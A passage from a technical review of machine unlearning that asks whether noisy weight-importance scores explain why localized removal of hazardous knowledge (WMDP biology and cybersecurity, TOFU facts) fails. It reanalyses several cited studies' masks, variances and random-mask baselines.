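Two halves of a set of virology papers are similar in style and format, so a harder test uses a second forget set from a different source, such as textbook chapters. The developer then compares the masks from the two sets. Each set should be the same size as the halves in the first check, so that any further drop in overlap comes from the change of source.

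The closest measurements in large language models concern refusals of harmful requests, not hazardous knowledge. In their study of safety weights, Li and colleagues built ten sets of 128 harmful requests and computed a mask from each set in four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They measured overlap as the number of weights in all ten masks divided by the number in at least one. With a gradient-based score, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the model and the mask density.

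They read these figures as low to moderate, but ten small masks chosen at random would have almost no overlap. The ten-way overlap also can't exceed the overlap of any pair. For one Llama 2 model at a density of 1%, it was 0.29, so every pair of masks typically overlapped by at least that much. In the normal model, a pairwise overlap of 0.29 requires a correlation of about 0.85 between the scores from two sets. Samples of 128 examples clearly contain a good deal of repeatable signal.

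Much of that overlap wasn't specific to safety. When Li and colleagues removed the 2% of weights that mattered most for ordinary requests, the overlap in the same model fell from 0.29 to 0.18. For a second score, which uses a weight's effect on the output instead of gradients, the overlap was between 0.55 and 0.72 across models and fell to between 0.25 and 0.37.

The study also compares the effect of changing the sample with the effect of changing the source. Nine of the ten sets came from one collection and the tenth from another. With a method that scores neurons, the overlap between the tenth set's masks and those of the other nine was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap among the nine. When Li and colleagues added the sets to the comparison one by one, adding the last of the nine lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the tenth set last lowered it by 23.7%.

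Two sources can produce masks with low overlap even when the scores are correct. Wu and colleagues found that differently worded prompts for the same grammar task activated different circuits in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups, with large overlaps within each group and almost none between them. If a model uses different weights for virology in research papers and in exam questions, each mask may be correct for its own format and miss the weights used for the other. A developer who finds high overlap between halves of the same source but low overlap between sources should therefore combine the sources, since adding more text from one source won't help.

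The same comparison is possible after the edit. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) removed knowledge using original and altered versions of a forget set, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the WMDP questions that the two edited models got wrong. This shows whether the models lost the same knowledge, but guessing alone produces a high overlap. If two models guess independently on four-choice questions, both miss about 56% of the questions and at least one misses about 94%, which gives an overlap of 0.60.

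### Retrained models

Two networks trained from different random starting points can use different neurons for the same job. When they do, weights in the same position don't correspond, so a low overlap between the two masks is not evidence of noise in the scores. The developer should instead compare the effects of the edit, or coarser measures such as the share of selected weights in each layer.

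Training a large language model repeatedly to study its hazardous knowledge takes too much compute. Researchers can instead fine-tune copies of one model on invented facts, which takes much less. Lanyon and colleagues did this in about ten minutes for a Llama model with a billion weights. The copies also start from the same weights, which makes their masks easier to compare.

Their main experiment used a small image classifier, ResNet-18. They trained it with 75 training seeds on CIFAR-100 and 75 on CIFAR-20, which sorts the same images into 20 broader classes. For five classes in each collection, they applied every unlearning method to every trained model with ten unlearning seeds, or 750 runs per class and method. Then they split the variance of the results into two parts:

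$$\sigma^2_{\text{overall}} = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$$

The first part is the variance between models, after averaging each model's ten runs. The second is the average variance between runs on the same model. With *I* trained models and *J* runs on each, the overall average has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

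More runs on one model can't reduce the first term. The next table gives the variances for SSD and its loss-free variant, in squared percentage points, averaged over the ten classes. The corrected code squares each example's gradient before averaging. Forget accuracy is accuracy on test images of the removed class, and retain accuracy is accuracy on the other classes.

| Method and code | Forget accuracy: training | Forget accuracy: unlearning | Retain accuracy: training | Retain accuracy: unlearning |
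|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original | 0.1 | 0.03 | 120 | 40 |
| SSD, corrected | 455 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Loss-free, original | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss-free, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The original SSD's average retain accuracy would have a variance of 124 if it came from ten runs on one model, and 16 if it came from one run on each of ten models.

The 40 in the first row is the most direct evidence here that noisy scores can affect a result. For a given trained model, the unlearning seed changes only how the images are shuffled into batches, yet retain accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The corrected code doesn't depend on the shuffle, so this variance disappears.

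### Did the correction make SSD more stable?

Lanyon and colleagues write that their correction improves stability across training seeds, and they support this with a chart of retain accuracy, which did become steadier for both methods. But the variance of SSD's forget accuracy rose from 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points). When they removed a narrower class from inside one of the 20 broad ones, forget accuracy also became less stable for both methods, with its variance rising from 6 to 295 for SSD and from 0.07 to 44 for the loss-free variant.

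The unchanged threshold probably explains much of this. If a weight's average gradient is zero over the full data but half a standard deviation from zero on the forget class, the original code overstates its ratio by a factor of 13.6 with batches of 64. Such a weight with a true ratio of 1 passes SSD's threshold of 10. The corrected code would not select it, so the same threshold selects far fewer weights.

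The original version may therefore have edited so much that it nearly always erased the class. Forget accuracy would then stay close to zero in every model, while the damage to other classes differed from model to model. The corrected version would edit less, protecting the other classes but removing the target class completely in some models and only partly in others. Until someone retunes the threshold, the experiment compares a heavy edit with a light one, and we can't tell which version's scores are better.

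The variance of 455 is an average across the ten classes, with a standard deviation of 529, so forgetting must have been very unstable for some classes and fairly stable for others. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring the corrected method's average forget accuracy to within one point would take about 1,750 trained models per class.

These variances are poor measurements of noise in the scores. Every run used the same training images and the same forget images. The zeros for the corrected code mean that the calculation is repeatable, but scores calculated from 500 images still have sampling error if those images stand for a wider class. The variance between models includes real differences in how each network stores the class. UNSIR, a method that trains on artificial noise and doesn't score weights, had a forget-accuracy variance of 39 between models.

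An outcome can also stay stable when the scores are noisy. Shuffling the batches changed the original SSD's retain accuracy by several points but barely changed its forget accuracy in the same runs. To measure noise in the scores, the developer has to compare the scores or masks directly.

### Noise in the evaluation

Small forget sets add another source of variation in outcomes. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) measured how far a network's internal activity still reveals the records it was supposed to forget. One of their measures finds the retained record most similar to each forgotten one and ranks that similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the forgotten record blends in. They repeated the test with five random forget sets for each of ten data tables and three removal fractions.

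The standard deviation between forget sets reached 0.112 with at most 12 records to forget, but was at most 0.015 with 1,000 or more. If the records are independent, going from 12 to 1,000 should divide the standard deviation by about nine, to 0.012. A second measure, which compares the edited network with a retrained one, fell from as much as 0.0048 to at most 0.0007. The small and large forget sets mostly came from different data tables, so size may not be the only cause of these drops.

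These figures describe noise in the evaluation, not in the weight scores, but the two are easy to confuse. A developer who compares two masks on a dozen examples may see a difference that would disappear if they tested another dozen.

### Stable and wrong

A mask can pass the first two checks and still be wrong if the same mistake occurs every time. Weight P from the earlier example has large gradients only on rare passages. If a retain sample of 128 passages contains none of them, neither do its two halves or any bootstrap sample. P's score is then far too high every time, and its selection frequency can be 100%. If the sample contains exactly one such passage, about 37% of bootstrap samples leave it out, so the selection frequency gives some warning.

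Agreement between two formulas isn't proof either. Habbati and colleagues ranked weights by their average forget gradient and by a version of the mean-squared gradient, and the resulting masks had overlaps of 0.83 and 0.94 at 50% density. But they squared each batch's gradient rather than each image's, which makes the second score resemble the first. A mistake in choosing the text, such as using a retain set with too little ordinary biology, will also affect every repeat, however large the samples.

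New retain documents can expose both kinds of error, especially if they come from subjects close to the hazardous one. A fresh sample of 128 passages has a 72% chance of including at least one that gives P a large gradient, and a sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes several. If a weight's ratio falls sharply on the new documents, the developer should remove it from the mask, no matter how often it was selected with the old ones.

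## Whether noisy scores are why removal fails

Noise in the scores can make a mask unstable, meaning that a new sample would select different weights, without causing removal to fail. The mask explains a failed removal only if better-chosen weights would have given a better result. If editing a random set of weights works just as well, the scores are useless and the noise in them does no harm.

The basic test is therefore to compare a ratio mask with a random mask of the same density. If they tie, the choice of weights may not matter, or it may matter a great deal while the scores are so noisy that the ratio mask is practically random. To tell these apart, we need a model in which we know where the knowledge is. We can also learn little about 1% masks from a tie between two 80% masks, because a random 80% mask already contains about 80% of the weights that hold the knowledge, wherever they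 are.

### Random masks on hazardous knowledge

Anjarlekar and Pombra made this comparison with Zephyr-7B and the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They trained only the selected weights, using negative preference optimization (NPO), a loss that makes the forget text less likely than it was under the original model. The table gives averages over three runs, all without GRIN's added noise.

| Weights edited | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
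|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 58.5% |
| All | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Highest ratio scores | 28.0% | 57.0% |
| Largest forget gradients | 27.4% | 56.5% |
| Random | 34.0% | 58.0% |

The random mask left accuracy six points higher than the ratio mask did. If the test used all 1,987 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point and a 95% interval for the gap runs from about three to nine points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between runs is harder to rule out, because Anjarlekar and Pombra don't report it. With three runs per mask, the gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation between runs were more than about 2.6 points.

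If the gap between the ratio mask and the random mask is real, the ratio mask contains some information about where to edit. But the random mask still lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 17 for the ratio mask. The ratio mask did no better than the forget-gradient mask or an edit of the whole model, with gaps well under one point. Dividing by the retain gradient is the step most exposed to noise, and it had no measurable benefit here for forgetting or MMLU accuracy. GRIN's added noise lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 26.0%, compared with 27.5% when the researchers added noise to all the weights, a gap of about one standard error.

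The result also depends on the training loss. Anjarlekar and Pombra repeated the experiment with gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The ratio and random masks both reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 26.1%, with MMLU accuracies of 58.2% and 57.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so a better mask could hardly have shown more forgetting. The random mask removed about as much as this test can measure and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point, so a developer using this loss had no need to locate the knowledge. Some choices of weights do fail, though, since editing only the last layers left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 45%.

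A single pair of accuracies can mislead when one edit is stronger than the other. With NPO, the random mask led to less forgetting but preserved slightly more of the model's general ability. The same problem is more obvious in a test on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, again with gradient difference. The model edited with the ratio mask still produced 57% of the key facts it was supposed to forget, compared with 39.5% for the random mask. But it also kept 78% of the facts it was supposed to retain, compared with 61%. We can't tell which mask is better without comparing them at the same level of retention.

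### A better score that may not be a less noisy one

Because of this trade-off, Kim and colleagues considered only models that kept at least 95% of their original general ability, then reported the one that forgot most. They tested FILA and VILA on Zephyr-7B, which answered 64% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning. The first column of results is for an ordinary low-rank adapter, which uses no importance scores. The inverted hinge loss lowers the probability of the correct next token and raises that of the most likely alternative.

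| Training loss | Ordinary adapter | FILA | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 55% | 61% | 37% |
| NPO | 57% | 61% | 35% |
| Inverted hinge | 60% | 61% | 48% |

FILA did worse than using no scores, while VILA did much better. With gradient difference, they differed by 24 points, or about 12 standard errors, counting only the error from the choice of questions. Neither method helped much on cybersecurity, where accuracy started at 44% and stayed between 39% and 44% for every combination.

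VILA's success on biology shows that the scores can matter. It doesn't follow that FILA failed because of sampling noise. VILA subtracts the squared mean from each mean-squared gradient, and this doesn't make the estimate more precise. If a weight's gradients are normal with mean μ and variance σ², we can derive the relative variance of its mean-squared gradient from *n* examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(2-\frac{2\mu^4}{(\mu^2+\sigma^2)^2}\right)$$

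This is at most 2/*n*, while the relative variance of an estimated variance is 2/(*n* − 1). Subtracting the mean therefore makes the relative sampling error slightly larger, or much larger if the mean dominates. If this step is what helped, it did so by changing what the score measures.

VILA's other change, the adapter shortcut, makes the comparison less clear. Multiplying noisy estimates increases their relative error, but each adapter gradient combines gradients from an entire row or column of weights. This means a tiny denominator for one weight can't produce an enormous score by itself, so the shortcut may protect VILA from the worst outliers.

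Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately only on TOFU, using the small language model Phi-1.5. Their measure of forgetting is the logarithm of a *p*-value, and values closer to zero are better. Subtracting the mean improved on FILA by an average of 1.94, 1.02 and 2.17 with the three losses, in the order of the table. The shortcut alone changed the results by 0.30, −0.32 and 0.82. If hazardous biology behaves like TOFU's facts about invented authors, most of VILA's advantage comes from measuring a different quantity.

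A further experiment supports this. Kim and colleagues drew 10% of TOFU's question-and-answer pairs at random as the forget set, so that it resembled the rest of the data. They left out the shortcut and used the inverted hinge loss. A Llama 2 model scored 0.65 with an ordinary adapter, 0.50 with FILA and 0.52 after they subtracted the mean (lower scores mean better forgetting). If the subtraction worked by reducing sampling error, it should have helped here too. It seems to help only when the forget set differs systematically from the other text.

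These results are sensitive to tuning, though. VILA's scores depend on the scale of the adapter's random starting values. With the inverted hinge loss, changing that scale moved the forgetting measure from −2.0 to −11.1. Kim and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning trials, but a difference of one or two units between methods could still come from a lucky setting.

### When researchers know the right weights

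Doubts about locating knowledge before editing it go back at least to 2023, when Peter Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, a technique for finding the layers responsible for a fact. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that the technique couldn't precisely predict which layers had the most influence on editing or removing knowledge.

Jia and colleagues responded with a new score, WAGLE, which multiplies each weight's forget gradient by the weight's value, then subtracts a term for interference with the retain set. It doesn't divide by an estimated importance, so a tiny denominator can't dominate the ranking. On TOFU with the NPO loss, the paper's average measure of forgetting was about the same for WAGLE (0.96) and a random mask (0.95), but general usefulness was higher with WAGLE (0.62) than with the random mask (0.42).

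The tests of WAGLE on WMDP don't include a random mask. Editing all of Zephyr-7B's weights with NPO lowered biology accuracy to 33.2% and MMLU accuracy from 58.2% to 37.5%. With WAGLE's mask, biology accuracy fell to 30.2% and MMLU accuracy to 50.3%. The mask limited the damage to MMLU accuracy, but a random mask might have done so too, because it also leaves some weights unchanged. The damage also depends on how well the full-model edit is done. When Anjarlekar and Pombra edited all the weights of the same model with the same loss, to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.1%.

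In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested WAGLE and two other localization methods against random selection. They scored value vectors, rows of a matrix in each feed-forward layer where, according to one theory, models store facts. To compare the methods fairly, they blended each edited model with the original in steps of 5% and measured forgetting and retention at every step. They then calculated the area under the resulting curve and the quality of forgetting when general ability had fallen to 95% of its starting level.

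A random 10% of the value vectors gave better results than the 10% that any localization method selected, on both measures and for both seven- to eight-billion-weight models. WAGLE originally scored single weights, so Lee and colleagues also ran that version on one model, with masks covering 80% of the weights. The random mask again did better, with an area of 0.536 compared with 0.532 for WAGLE.

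Such results could still mean that the scores were too noisy to find the right weights. Lee and colleagues removed this possibility with a second experiment:

1. They trained a model only on the TOFU facts it should keep. This model represents perfect unlearning.
2. They chose 10% of its value vectors at random and taught it the facts to be forgotten by changing only those vectors.
3. They tried to remove the facts by editing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

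In the third step, the first option uses a mask with no estimation error, and the second uses one that contains none of the vectors that learned the facts. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for two models, four training losses and two measures, with five random seeds each. The correct location did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance, and no *p*-value was below 0.3.

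This is the strongest evidence against blaming noise, because even a perfect mask didn't help. But large *p*-values don't prove that the two options are equal. In one typical comparison, the areas were 0.593 for the correct vectors and 0.586 for the others. If the seeds are independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.03, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The facts were also about invented people and had been added to the model recently. Knowledge a model acquires over months of ordinary training may behave differently.

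Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct training signal, training the selected vectors so that every feed-forward layer's outputs matched those of the model that had never seen the facts. The wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones. Apparently a network can cancel something it has learned in many ways, not all of which involve the weights in which it was learned.

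### What the edit leaves inside the network

Matching a model's answers doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. Habbati and colleagues looked inside ResNet-18 image classifiers after training them to give wrong labels for one class. They edited either the whole network or only half its weights, chosen by largest average gradient, by mean-squared gradient or at random. Every version stopped recognizing the class in its final output.

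To see what remained, they took five images of the forgotten class and averaged the network's internal activity on them. They then tested whether the activity on other images of that class was closer to this average than to the averages for the remaining classes. The table shows the share of images this method identified in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Network | Images identified |
|---|---|
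| Largest average gradients | 93.2% |
| Largest mean-squared gradients | 93.4% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| All weights edited | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Never trained | 25.5% |

Habbati and colleagues decided in advance to treat results that differed by less than five points as equivalent, and the four edits met this criterion. In a similar comparison on three classes, with mask densities from 10% to 70%, results for the average-gradient and random masks also differed only slightly. All the edits left the class far easier to recover than in the retrained network.

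The same measure was inconclusive on CIFAR-100, where it identified only about 26% of images even in the retrained network. A trained linear classifier gave steadier results on both collections and found no meaningful difference between the masks. But the classifier identified 91.8% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images in the retrained network, compared with 98.0% after the average-gradient edit, so most of what it detects is general visual structure that doesn't depend on having seen the class.

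It is less clear why the gradient masks were no better than random. The two gradient criteria selected nearly the same weights, so the result doesn't depend on which one a developer uses. But both criteria used the same images, so they shared much of their sampling error. Masks for different classes had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.40, compared with 0.33 by chance, and they overlapped just as much with a mask computed from the retain set. Habbati and colleagues conclude that the masks are barely specific to the class.

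The overlaps alone don't prove this, because both accurate masks for unrelated classes and masks full of noise could overlap at close to the chance level. A mask from a second set of images of the same class would help to distinguish these cases, but the comparisons didn't include one. Poor specificity is still the more natural reading, because the retain gradients were concentrated in the same late layers as the forget gradients. Those layers accounted for about 92% of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10.

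A ratio score is supposed to cancel this kind of shared pattern, so the result may not carry over to ratio masks. Habbati and colleagues subtracted the retain gradients from the forget gradients and found little improvement in specificity, but they tested this on only one class and one trained model.

They also froze the late layers and edited only the early ones, which contain about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. But on CIFAR-100, the five-image method identified 59% of the forgotten images after this edit, compared with 25.5% after the average-gradient edit. The location of an edit can therefore affect what remains inside the network even when it makes no difference to the final answers.

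### Retraining weights and deleting them

Lee and colleagues' experiment would have had a different result if they had reset weights instead of training them. Only the chosen value vectors changed when the model learned the new facts, so restoring their earlier values would have recovered the perfectly unlearned model exactly. Restoring any other vectors would have left the facts in place. Knowing the location is therefore essential for resetting or deleting weights, but it doesn't help when the facts are removed by training, which can compensate by changing weights anywhere in the network.

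Noise in the scores matters more for such edits. Suppose the 1% of a model's weights with the highest true ratios hold the hazardous knowledge. In the normal model used earlier, a 1% mask with a reliability of 0.5 includes 27% of these weights, so deleting the masked weights would leave the other 73% in place. With a reliability of 0.9, 33% would remain.

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, support this kind of edit for image classifiers. Their method resets the weights it considers most critical for the forget set, then retrains them. They report better unlearning than both full-model edits and earlier localized methods, on three image datasets with three network types. They found that choosing weights without looking at the forget set gave good forgetting or good general accuracy, but never both.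 However, they caution that unlearning in language models is a substantially different problem.

If a language model learned virology during its original training, there are no earlier weights without that knowledge to restore. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests selective gradient masking, which reserves one of the 32 attention heads and a small group of feed-forward neurons in each block of a model. Text labeled as hazardous can change only the reserved weights. The model processes some of the harmless text with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

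The method doesn't require estimating a ratio, but it still depends on labels. In one test, the researchers treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge in a bilingual model with 64 million weights and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the rest of the model had learned only about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. The unlabeled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights, even though nothing forced it to.

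When the researchers measured gradients without masking, Spanish text produced much stronger gradients in the reserved weights, relative to the weights' size, than English text did. Gradients can therefore reveal where knowledge is stored, at least in a small model whose training kept it in one place.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

The same researchers trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and then trained it on a mixture that was half biology. They counted the steps it needed to predict biology text as well as a model that had not undergone removal. Each step contained 260,000 tokens of biology.

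| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Biology articles left out of training | 325 |
| Biology and related subjects left out | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The model recovered the knowledge seven times faster after RMU than after selective gradient masking, so RMU probably left much of it in place. Selective gradient masking resisted recovery as well as never showing the model the biology articles. It required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

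Knowing where the knowledge is stored may not fully explain this durability. Filtering the training data doesn't assign knowledge to any location, and it worked about as well. These methods keep most of the biology out of the weights that remain in the final model, while RMU has to remove it from a model that has already learned it. The researchers didn't include a ratio mask, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a more accurate one would have slowed relearning. General biology in a small model is also an imperfect substitute for hazardous knowledge in a large one.

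Recovery doesn't always take further training. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites earlier work in which supposedly removed information returned when someone merely rephrased a question.

### What ten times the data would change

At least four explanations for failed removal fit some of this evidence. The scores may be too noisy. The knowledge may be spread over so many weights that no small mask can cover them. A weight may be important for using the knowledge without storing it. Or the training loss may only suppress the model's answers, whichever weights it changes.

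A developer could test these explanations by scoring the weights on ten times as many independent documents. The mask density and the text used for the edit would have to stay the same, because changing either could itself improve the edit. Under the normal model, a reliability of 0.5 would rise to 0.91. The share of correct weights in a 1% mask would rise from 27% to about two thirds, and the overlap between masks from two halves of the data would rise from 0.03 to about 0.25.

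| Explanation | Masks from new documents | Removal with a small mask |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Agree much more often | Improves and pulls ahead of a random mask |
| Knowledge spread over many weights | May agree more often | Remains incomplete until the mask is much larger |
| Importance without storage | Agree more often | Still misses the weights that store the knowledge |
| Suppressed answers | May agree more often | Relearning remains fast |

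Larger samples don't make GRIN's scores less noisy for weights whose true average gradients are zero. So if removal didn't improve with ten times the data, noise could still be the cause when the score is a ratio of average gradients. For a ratio of mean-squared gradients, the same result would be strong evidence against noise, unless the gradients have extremely heavy tails.

Noisy scores could plausibly explain poor results when a method deletes or shrinks a small set of weights. They are a weak explanation for the failures of localized retraining, because Lee and colleagues' perfect mask didn't help. They can't explain why edits to the entire model leave knowledge behind, since those edits don't use a mask.

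The evidence that knowledge is widely spread is mostly indirect. Anjarlekar and Pombra found that their mask selected weights fairly evenly across all layers, and they suggest that the forget set's influence is distributed the same way. But noisy scores could also produce an even mask. Spread also can't be the only problem, because Lee and colleagues confined the facts to 10% of the value vectors and targeting the correct location still gave no clear advantage.

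A weight could plausibly be important for an answer without storing the knowledge behind it, because information has to pass through many weights on its way to an answer. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning changed how a model retrieved knowledge but left the value vectors that stored it largely intact. The Spanish experiment shows that gradients sometimes do identify the weights that store knowledge, so this explanation may apply to some models more than others.

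Suppression best fits cases where a model stops giving the answers but keeps the knowledge, such as the image classifiers and the rapid recovery after RMU. It doesn't explain FILA's results on WMDP, because the model still answered 61% of the biology questions correctly. VILA succeeded with the same training losses, which suggests that FILA's scores were at least partly responsible for its failure.

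Selective gradient masking would allow a more direct test. Before deleting the weights reserved for hazardous knowledge, researchers could compute ratio scores for the whole model and count how many of the reserved weights appear in a mask of the same size. They could then repeat the count using scores computed from ten times as many documents. If the mask then includes far more of the reserved weights, noise caused the earlier misses. If the mask becomes stable but still misses most of them, the ratio is measuring something other than where the knowledge is stored.
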